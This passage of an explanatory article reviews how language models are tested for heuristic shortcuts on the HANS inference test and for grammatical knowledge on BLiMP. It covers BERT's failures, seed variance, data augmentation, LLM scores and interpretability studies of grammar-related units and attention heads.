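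McCoy and colleagues controlled for two other reasons a model might get an item right or wrong. If a test asked whether "The student read the book" entails "The book read the student", a model could answer no just because books don't read. They therefore used nouns such as "doctor", "lawyer" and "actor", which can plausibly be the subject or object of almost any verb in the test. They also avoided unfamiliar uses of verbs. "The managers heard the secretary resigned" does not entail "The managers heard the secretary", but a model can learn this only if its training data includes "heard" followed by a whole clause. They kept only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the item needs.

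HANS also merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "non-entailment", which avoids disputes over which of the two applies. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may have helped the judge too, so the reversed sentence is neutral, but many annotators would call it a contradiction.

Controlling the sentences this tightly makes them odd. Few people write "The lawyer by the actor ran", so a HANS score is poor evidence of how often a model will fail on ordinary text.

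### High scores on MNLI, near zero on half of HANS

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes words in sequence; SPINN, which combines them along a parse tree; and BERT, then among the best models available.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, shortcut right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong | HANS overall |
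| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |

The last column shows why the overall HANS score needs to be read alongside the scores for the two halves of the test. A program that always answers "entailment" gets 15,000 of the 30,000 items right, a score of 50%. Random guessing also scores about 50% overall, but it scores about 50% on each half, while the program gets every entailment item right and all the others wrong. The first three models are much closer to the program.

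BERT's accuracy varied across the lexical overlap items where the rule fails. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators") and 0% on passives ("The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers"), but 39% on conjunctions ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" → "The presidents saw the tourists"). A model that strictly followed the overlap rule would score 0% on all three types, so BERT was also using some other information.

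SPINN did better than ESIM and Decomposable Attention on the subsequence and constituent items, despite being the weakest of the four models on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues took this as a sign that MNLI contains some evidence against the shortcuts, and that a model built around syntax can use it. But the margin is small, and SPINN was also the least accurate on items where the shortcuts give the right answer, so part of its advantage may come from answering "entailment" slightly less often.

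### People make different mistakes

To check whether HANS was simply too hard, McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of it to crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and to three linguists who had not heard of the project. The crowdworkers averaged 76% and the linguists 97%. An earlier study measured 92% for the same kind of crowdworker on MNLI, so people do find HANS harder. The 76% is also somewhat inflated, because it excludes the 105 of 200 participants who failed at least one very easy control item.

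But the crowdworkers' errors differed from BERT's. They got 75% of the entailment items and 77% of the non-entailment items right, whereas BERT got about 97% and 12%. Someone who relied on word overlap would, like BERT, have done far better on the entailment items. The crowdworkers seem to have made ordinary mistakes or been confused by some of the sentences.

These averages could still hide shortcut-like errors on particular patterns. Some of the subsequence templates come from research on sentences that mislead human readers. In one experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered yes when asked whether Jerry played the violin.

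### Adding 30,000 items to the training data

If the models learned the shortcuts from MNLI, better training data should remove them. To test this, McCoy and colleagues generated another 30,000 items from the same 30 templates, added them to MNLI (an increase of about 8%), and retrained the models. BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. Decomposable Attention reached only 26% on the lexical overlap items where the rule fails, because it has no access to word order.

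BERT might have achieved this by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the 30 patterns out of the added data and tested the model on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results.

| Pattern left out of the added data | Correct answer | MNLI only | With the other patterns added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
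| The judge behind the lawyer thanked the actors. → The actors thanked the lawyer. | Non-entailment | 25% | 97% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Entailment | 100% | 0% |
| The athlete who the judges saw called the manager. → The judges saw the athlete. | Entailment | 98% | 20% |

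The first two rows show real generalisation, because BERT had seen no added items of that pattern. BERT did not generalise from one kind of passive to the other. When all the added passives were labelled "entailment", it gave that label to the non-entailed passives too and stayed at 0% on them. When they were all labelled "non-entailment", it got every entailed passive wrong, although it had previously got them all right. BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut, which is to assign a label to any passive premise without checking who did what.

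The added items also helped on other researchers' test set of comparisons, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". On items where the overlap rule fails, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, so what BERT learned from them may apply mainly to sentences of similar length.

### A hundred copies of the same model

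A single training run can be a poor guide to what a model of that type will learn. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, starting from the same pretrained network each time. They varied only the order of the training items and the random starting values of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

The 100 copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the items on average. On HANS, however, they differed widely. The table shows their results on the lexical overlap items where the rule fails, next to those from the original HANS paper.

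| Pattern | Original result | Lowest of 100 | Average | Highest of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 25% | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 18% | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 39% | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The original BERT was below average on every pattern. This training procedure can produce the often-cited 0% on subject-object swaps, but it can also produce 66%. The 0% on passives is much more reliable, since no copy scored above 4%. Someone who compared two model designs by training each once could easily mistake random variation between training runs for a difference in design.

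McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can settle into many solutions that are equally good on MNLI, and that the one a run reaches depends on chance. A later finding by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They sorted the 100 copies by whether their settings lie in the same low-loss region, or "basin", and got essentially the same two groups as when sorting by accuracy on the lexical overlap items. The copies that use syntax and the copies that rely on shared words have therefore reached separate solutions, although their MNLI scores are nearly equal.

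McCoy, Min and Linzen proposed reducing the variation by using models with stronger built-in preferences for some solutions over others. They also proposed using training data that covers more constructions, so that fewer solutions can fit the data without accounting for those constructions.

### A few hundred swapped sentences

Min and colleagues tried the second remedy on a much smaller scale to find out why BERT failed. Their Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis was that BERT's pretraining had not taught it the relevant syntax. Their Missed Connection Hypothesis was that BERT had learned the syntax, but too little in MNLI trained it to use that syntax for inference. If the Missed Connection Hypothesis was right, a few examples of one construction should improve BERT's performance on others too, whereas if pretraining was at fault, BERT would need many examples of each.

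"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" created new examples by swapping the subject and object of sentences from MNLI. For example, it paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair as non-entailment. The process was automatic, and some mislabelled pairs were accepted. If the buyer met the seller, for instance, the seller probably met the buyer, so the non-entailment label would be wrong.

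Adding 1,215 of these items, about 0.3% of the training data, raised BERT's average accuracy from 28% to 73% on the lexical overlap items where the rule fails. MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. On the subject-object swap itself, accuracy reached 53% with 101 added items and 100% with 405. Accuracy also rose on constructions absent from the added items, from 41% to 89% for prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% for relative clauses. Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels had no effect, so exposure to strange word orders alone does not explain the improvement.

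That is good evidence for a missed connection in these constructions. It also fits what Renduchintala and Bhatia found, which is that a small amount of targeted text fixed most of the grammatical patterns a model handled worst, although their model had to learn the patterns themselves.

BERT again did poorly on passives. It scored only 13% on them after training with the swapped sentences, and adding passive sentences instead left its score at 1%. Min and colleagues concluded that pretraining may not have taught BERT the passive well enough. BERT did master passives when the 30,000 added HANS-like items included both kinds, so it could learn them, but apparently not from a small set of added examples.

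The remedy also made BERT less accurate on the items where the overlap rule is right, because the model was now less likely to answer "entailment". Accuracy improved much less on the subsequence items, although it rose from 2% to 50% on one pattern of that type, "The managers heard the secretary resigned" → "The managers heard the secretary".

Training data can also strengthen the overlap shortcut. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) had one copy of Llama 2 7B, a small LLM from Meta, write new MNLI-style items and used them to train another. They expected this to reinforce the shortcut, and complete overlap was more common in the generated data (3.9% of entailment items, against 1.6% in MNLI). But the effect on HANS was inconsistent, and in most settings training on the generated data was only somewhat worse than training on more MNLI data.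 The shortcut became dominant only when Zhang and Pavlick selected the generated items so that complete overlap always meant "entailment". Accuracy then fell towards zero on the lexical overlap items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Researchers have also changed the training method instead of the data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to find shortcuts automatically and train a model to depend on them less. The method raised BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap items where the rule fails from 9.5% to 54.3%, and lowered its MNLI score by about one point. The three runs behind the higher figure varied by about 19 points either way, so chance differences between runs remain a problem.

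### What large language models score

Most developers had stopped reporting NLI scores by the time LLMs arrived. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues say that the GPT-3 paper was the only major release paper to include them. They seem to have missed *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which has an appendix on HANS. Most of the evidence about LLMs therefore comes from outside researchers, who have used different prompts and model versions.

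LLMs can also be tested on HANS without fine-tuning on MNLI, the training data that seems to have taught BERT the shortcuts. If they do better, the reason could be their size or the lack of fine-tuning. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned both GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa on MNLI. The two did about equally well on HANS, which suggests that size alone was not enough to improve performance.

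*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed breakdown for models that only received instructions. Each cell lists the accuracy where the shortcut is right, then the accuracy where it is wrong.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| Gemini Pro | 76% | 81 / 98 | 89 / 49 | 78 / 47 |
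| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57% | 70 / 84 | 59 / 58 | 68 / 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 54 / 96 | 58 / 74 | 49 / 76 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54% | 99 / 42 | 100 / 6 | 96 / 1 |

GPT-4 correctly answered all the lexical overlap items on which BERT had done badly, including swaps and passives. It still lost over 20 points on subsequence items when the shortcut gave the wrong answer. Llama 2 13B looks much like BERT. Mistral 7B has the opposite bias and rejects many hypotheses that follow from the premise.

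Putting three random MNLI items in the prompt as examples made several models worse. Llama 2 70B's accuracy where the shortcuts are wrong fell from 35–54% to 2–4%, while it scored almost 100% where they are right, because it answered "entailment" almost every time. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy where the shortcut is wrong from 80% to 94% on constituent items but lowered it from 74% to 61% on subsequence items.

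Madaan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models did poorly on HANS with no examples in the prompt and much better with a few, possibly because such models need examples just to learn the answer format. Madaan and colleagues also searched the training text of two models of their own and found almost no HANS items, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain those two models' scores.

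Studies disagree about how well GPT-4 does on HANS. The figures from Yuan and colleagues average about 90% overall, but *C2PO* (2025), which proposes a training method to reduce shortcuts, reports only 65.1%. A 25-point gap for nominally the same model means that the prompt or the version of GPT-4 affects the score about as much as the reliance on word overlap that HANS was built to measure. *C2PO*'s own model, built on one from DeepSeek, scored 99.6% on HANS but only 65.9% on MNLI, where GPT-4 scored 80.1%, so a near-perfect HANS score does not mean a model is good at inference generally.

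Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, measured 82% on HANS for GPT-4o, compared with 57% for BERT and 65% for BERT with the swapped sentences added. When they also gave GPT-4o a diagram of each sentence's meaning, written out as text, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made GPT-4o more inclined to answer "non-entailment". Models typically err on HANS by answering "entailment" too often, so a score can improve because a new bias offsets the old one.

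### Current models on MNLI with the nouns removed

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024 or earlier. For models in use at the end of 2026, the closest evidence comes from a different experiment. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from NLI items, which often leaves too little for a person to answer, and checked how much of each model's accuracy survived. They measured this as

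share retained = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on full items − chance).

Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 88.9% on full MNLI items. With no nouns in the items, it still got about 68% right, retaining 63% of its margin over chance. The seven LLMs that answered without first reasoning retained between 36% and 70% of their margins. On ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, the same seven retained only 14% to 29%. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, retained similar shares on MNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%), but the test used just 400 items per task.

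The models could have memorised MNLI, which has been online for years. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that models did better on items whose premises appeared in their training text. They also wrote 368 new items from text published after 1 September 2026. When they removed the nouns, all eight LLMs kept more of their accuracy on new items written in MNLI's style than on new items written to avoid words that hint at the answer, such as negations in contradictions. When they instead removed small grammatical words, which include many of those hints, the models kept more of their accuracy on the items written to avoid them.

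This is strong evidence that much of MNLI can still be solved by shortcuts and that current models can use them. It's weaker evidence that they rely on shortcuts when they have the whole sentence, since a model that understands a sentence may still make a reasonable guess from what is left of it. The cues were also mostly individual words, so the experiment doesn't show whether current models would be misled by the complete word overlap in HANS.

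### Bowman's warning about outdated failures

Samuel Bowman, who with Dahl had defended the same-distribution test, accepts in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that HANS and similar tests exposed real weaknesses and corrected inflated claims. But he objects that researchers went on to cite these failures as if they applied to newer and better models.

The main example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who added distracting text to the passages in a reading-comprehension test. The score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, the model XLNet scored 89 on the original test and 69 on the altered one, roughly halving the error rate on the altered test. Yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems, including a 2020 proposal for a new kind of leaderboard by Linzen, who had also helped create HANS.

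Bowman calls a milder form of this "The Long Shadow of BERT". In a sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models, none studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. A reader of that literature would compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Bowman thinks this damages researchers' credibility with companies that can see their systems working, and leaves society less prepared for what more capable systems will do.

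As a rule of thumb, Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it.

The original HANS paper does well by Bowman's rule. It named its models, and BERT was state of the art at the time. McCoy and colleagues targeted shortcuts that MNLI-trained models were likely to have, but they did not select items by checking which ones a model got wrong, so a low score was not inevitable. A model that had learned the task could have scored 97%, as the linguists did. The paper's main weakness, which the rule does not cover, was that it relied on a single run that made BERT look unusually bad on subject-object swaps.

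Citing that result today as a limit of language models would be the kind of underclaiming Bowman describes, because GPT-4 correctly answered every lexical overlap item for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Calling the problem solved because of that one figure would be just as misleading, since GPT-4 missed about a quarter of the subsequence items and a fifth of the constituent items for which those shortcuts give the wrong answer.

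Researchers also have a motive to keep using weak models, because a new remedy looks best when the original system performs badly. *UNMASK* was still using BERT in 2026, and the lowest GPT-4 score comes from *C2PO*, which was promoting an alternative. Both facts are reasons to look for a second measurement, though neither makes the numbers wrong. Bowman points out that researchers routinely check whether new models repeat the previous generation's successes, but much less often check whether they repeat its failures.

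## BLiMP and whether models use the grammar they know

Min and colleagues' results suggest that BERT had learned some grammar that it did not use for inference. Measuring what a model has learned, apart from what it uses, requires a test of grammar alone. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), is the most widely used such test and contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

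Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled the slots from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words, each marked with its grammatical properties. The 67 sets fall under 12 broader phenomena. The table gives one example pair from each of seven phenomena. It also gives the accuracy of GPT-2, the best of the four models tested, and of an individual person on all the pairs for that phenomenon.

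| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | GPT-2 | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pronoun agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. | 80.1% | 87.3% |
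| Negative polarity | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% | 84.9% |

Negative polarity items are words like "ever" and "any", which need a negative or similar context. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of, so "bikes" has to move with "which".

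Because a program picks the words, some sentences are implausible, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues point out that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in probability should still come from the grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticises the sentences for their low structural diversity. A thousand pairs from one template mostly repeat the same test with different words.

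### Scoring one pair

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence. Since the result is tiny, researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + log P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …

The numbers below are invented. They are natural logarithms, so values closer to zero mean higher probabilities.

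| Token | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| These | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| casseroles | −11.0 | −11.0 |
| disgust / disgusts | −9.0 | −10.5 |
| Kayla | −10.0 | −10.2 |
| . | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | −35.0 | −36.7 |

The model passes because −35.0 is higher than −36.7. The gap of 1.7 means the grammatical sentence is about 5.5 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. The size of the gap does not affect the score, so a model would also pass with a gap of 0.01.

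Most of the gap here comes from the verb, but later words can also determine which sentence gets the higher probability. In Warstadt and colleagues' example, "The cats are numerous", a model could favour the right sentence without having linked the verb to "cats", because "are numerous" is far more common than "is numerous". To check for this effect, they compared probabilities only at the word where the grammar goes wrong, in the sets that allowed it. Average scores were similar, though results differed for some sets.

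### How token length distorts the comparison

Suppose the model's vocabulary has no single token for "disgusts", so the word becomes "disgust" (−9.0) followed by "s" (−1.5). The total for the ungrammatical sentence is still −36.7, but it now has six tokens instead of five. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, scores BLiMP by the average log-probability per token. That average is −35.0 / 5 = −7.0 for the grammatical sentence and −36.7 / 6 = −6.1 for the ungrammatical one, so the model now fails even though its predictions have not changed. The extra "s" was easy to predict and pulled the average up.

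Plain totals can be misleading in the opposite direction. A model that has learned nothing about agreement might give all the shared tokens the same log-probabilities in both sentences. It would still pass this pair, because the extra "s" token can only lower the ungrammatical sentence's total. It would fail "This casserole disgusts Kayla", where the grammatical sentence has the extra token.

Warstadt and colleagues made the two sentences in each pair equal in length, but they measured length in vocabulary entries, which a model may split into different numbers of tokens. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) avoids this problem by using only pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens. This is the cleanest solution, although it discards some of the test pairs.

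### How people and models score

To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people choose the better sentence in five pairs from each set, giving 6,700 judgements. The majority choice matched the label on 96.4% of pairs, while individual choices matched it 88.6% of the time. A majority vote cancels out most individual slips and quirks, so a model that scores 90% does better than a typical person but still misses some pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

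GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall. A model that predicts each word from only the previous four scored 61.2%, so knowing common short phrases is not enough to do well on BLiMP. GPT-2 was less reliable on agreement than the table suggests. Its accuracy fell by 22 points when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake".

Warstadt and colleagues warn that a high score on one set doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned a rule. "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical because "what" fills the gap where the object of "find" would normally go. The models they tested usually detected the error when a sentence had a question word but no gap, but failed when a sentence had "that" and a gap with nothing to fill it. A model that had learned how question words and gaps go together should handle both cases.

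*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review of 337 papers published up to July 2025, is the best overview of the years since. It collected BLiMP scores from 25 of those papers, 11 of which broke the scores down by phenomenon. Only eight of the 368 scores for individual phenomena were no better than guessing, and the best model matched or beat people in seven of the 11 categories compared. The average score was 72%, lower than GPT-2's, because many of the models were small.

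Scores varied widely within each phenomenon, mostly because some models were better at grammar overall, as shown by the models ranking in much the same order on every phenomenon. The phenomena also differed in difficulty. Every kind of agreement had a median above 85%, but binding, argument structure, negative polarity, quantifiers and islands all had medians below 75%. So did control and raising, which concern verbs and adjectives that take an infinitive (as in "There was bound to be a fish escaping"). Graichen and colleagues describe these harder cases as involving both syntax and meaning.

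The review is heavily weighted towards old models. BERT accounts for 30% of its results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%, which supports Bowman's complaint about BERT's continued dominance in research. The review is also weighted towards English, the only language studied in 69% of the papers. The results from outside the standard benchmarks cover 113 languages, and in these results accuracy rose by about seven points with each step up a scale of how much digital text and software a language has. High English scores therefore probably overstate how well models handle the grammar of most other languages.

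### Asking for a judgement

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models to judge sentences one at a time rather than in pairs. Their prompt was "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They tested ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) on 80 sentences covering eight phenomena. Half of the sentences were grammatical. Each model judged every sentence ten times, which gave 2,400 answers.

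The models averaged 57.2% accuracy and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. Because half the sentences were grammatical, each model's accuracy and share of "yes" answers together determine how often it accepted grammatical sentences and how often it accepted ungrammatical ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Answered "yes" | "Yes" to grammatical | "Yes" to ungrammatical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
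| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

All three models accepted grammatical sentences somewhat more often than ungrammatical ones, so the grammar had some effect on their answers. But none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Davinci3's score is excellent on the grammatical half alone, as BERT's was on the half of HANS where "entailment" is correct.

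The models' answers were also inconsistent: in ten attempts at the same sentence, the less frequent answer appeared 1.84 times on average. Eighty native speakers judging the same sentences did about as well as the models on the grammatical ones and much better on the ungrammatical ones. The speakers' answers also became more consistent with repetition, unlike the models'. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

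### Measuring the same sentences another way

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reanalysed the same material. They paired each of the 80 sentences with a new one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, then compared the probabilities of the two, as BLiMP does. Accuracy was at or near 100% for every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another ("The cheese that the mouse that the cat chased ate was stale"). People scored only 47.1% on the centre-embedding sentences.

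The more a sentence's surprisal (its negative log-probability) exceeded its partner's, the fewer people accepted it. The correlation was −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. Some of the "errors" in the human data look like real disagreement about English. For instance, 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had labelled ungrammatical.

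Hu and colleagues also found a flaw in the comparison with people. The participants had to press C for correct or N for not correct, whereas the models could reply freely and Dentella and colleagues coded the replies. When Hu and colleagues gave models the exact instruction that people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared for all except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than the participants, judged by the original labels. Davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance.

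The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) largely sided with Hu and colleagues, and the new results rule out the claim that these models had not learned the grammar. However, Hu and colleagues did not address the unstable answers, and two of the four models still could not give a usable judgement when asked for one.

### The limits of probabilities and judgements

A paired comparison shows whether a grammatical change affects a model's predictions when the rest of the sentence stays the same. It doesn't show that the model can tell whether a single sentence is grammatical, because a sentence's probability also depends on its meaning. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) illustrates this with the eight strings formed by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Because people mostly talk about one moon, "The moons emerge"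 can be less probable than "The moon emerge", although only the first is grammatical. No probability cut-off would then classify both correctly.

A prompted judgement shows what answer a user will get, but a wrong answer is hard to interpret. The model may lack the grammar, may not connect it with the phrase "grammatically correct", or may be biased towards answering "yes". Dentella and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that if critics can dismiss any test that people pass as unsuitable for models, nobody could disprove the claim that models have human-like language. That is a fair reply to someone who bases the claim on fluent output, but a weaker one to Hu and colleagues, who offered a test that the models could have failed.

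More recently, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, examined the lists of numbers that 25 models compute internally for each sentence, instead of using prompts or probabilities. They averaged these lists over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, then classified each new sentence by where it fell along the direction from one average to the other. They fitted this classifier to sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. It worked on 13% of the 67 sets for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% for a model with 14 billion.

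To check that the classifier was not just detecting probable sentences, Li and Kim refitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. This is good evidence that larger models distinguish grammatical sentences from merely likely ones, one sentence at a time. However, the classifier was generally less accurate than a paired comparison, and finding this information in a model does not show that the model uses it.

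### Knowing a structure and using it

Davinci2 and davinci3 clearly had grammatical knowledge that they did not use when answering questions. The probabilities they assigned separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones almost perfectly, but their answers about the same sentences were close to chance. BERT similarly scored well on agreement but failed on subject-object swaps in HANS. A high BLiMP score therefore does not show that a model uses grammar to answer questions or draw inferences.

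Very little of the research addresses this gap. Of the 337 papers in Graichen and colleagues' review, 42 used an established benchmark; 29 of those used BLiMP and one used HANS. In the same review, 85% of 147 studies succeeded in extracting syntactic information from a model's internal state. Their success rates hardly differed between phenomena, even though models' accuracy on them differs a great deal. Success in extracting syntactic information is therefore a poor guide to how well the model can use it.

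Stronger evidence comes from changing a model's internals and observing its behaviour. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did this with seven open models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each BLiMP set, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units (individual numbers output by the network's layers) whose values differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half.

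Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for a random 1% of units. The drop varied widely between models, with Google's Gemma losing 20.9 points and a DeepSeek model losing only 0.8.

Different kinds of agreement also relied partly on the same units. The units for subject-verb, pronoun and determiner-noun agreement ("that chair", not "that chairs") overlapped by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena, and about 1% expected by chance. No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 BLiMP test sets, which is evidence against a general-purpose grammar component.

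Some of the units shared between kinds of agreement may respond to any unexpected word. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement. The experiment also measured only BLiMP accuracy, so it shows that models use these units to predict grammatical sentences, but not whether they use them for anything else.

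### Amplifying attention heads on HANS

Kumon and Yanaka studied whether models use their knowledge of grammar in a task. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of a sentence to another, mainly using sentences with a filler and a gap. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" fills the role of the person liked, so the sentence is complete. "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs another word, such as "her".

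To find the responsible heads, Kumon and Yanaka ran a model on both sentences, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how far this shifted the prediction between a full stop and "her". In Pythia 1B, a small open model, three heads had the largest effect. The same three mattered in all seven constructions they tested, including questions, relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the man that the boss scared". The researchers found no comparable shared mechanism for negative polarity items, which fits the lower BLiMP scores for that phenomenon.

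They then multiplied the output of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and reran BLiMP. Amplification raised accuracy on most of the filler-gap sets where there was room for improvement. It did not noticeably improve accuracy on islands, binding, negative polarity or quantifiers. Subject-verb agreement improved only where another noun or clause came between the subject and the verb, so the heads may help track relations between distant words in general.

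For HANS, Kumon and Yanaka used a version of Gemma 3 1B trained to follow instructions, and amplified the heads that handle filler-gap sentences.

| Strength of the heads | HANS accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 51.6% |
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 52.3% |
| 1.2 | 53.5% |
| 1.5 | 54.9% |

Accuracy rose each time they strengthened the heads and fell when they weakened them. This is some of the most direct evidence that the parts of a model that process grammar contribute to its inferences. It also fits the BLiMP result, since HANS contains many sentences like "The senator near the lawyer danced", where a second noun separates the subject from its verb.

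But the effect is small. A program that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, so the model improved from 2.3 to 4.9 points above that level. Kumon and Yanaka ran each experiment once and reported only the overall HANS score, which could also have risen because the model became less likely to answer "entailment". Separate scores for the two halves of HANS would help show why the score rose, as would a comparison with other heads amplified by the same amount.

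### Models with built-in syntax

Another approach is to build sentence structure into the model, so that it must use that structure to predict the next word. *GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that draws a graph of the links between words as it produces them, such as the link from a verb to its subject. The model then uses features of the graph, including the distance between two words in it, to adjust its attention to each earlier word. Huang and colleagues trained several versions on newspaper text, using different kinds of graph.

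The grammar tests were every tenth BLiMP pair and the SG test suites, which check whether the probability of a particular word or phrase changes as the grammar requires. The table compares an ordinary model, a larger ordinary model, and two versions of GiLT. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity | BLiMP (10% sample) | SG test suites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
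| Ordinary model | 14.8 | 75.1% | 72.1% |
| Larger ordinary model | 14.7 | 75.4% | 71.8% |
| GiLT with meaning-based graphs | 14.9 | 75.7% | 79.7% |
| GiLT with syntax trees | 15.5 | 76.1% | 72.3% |

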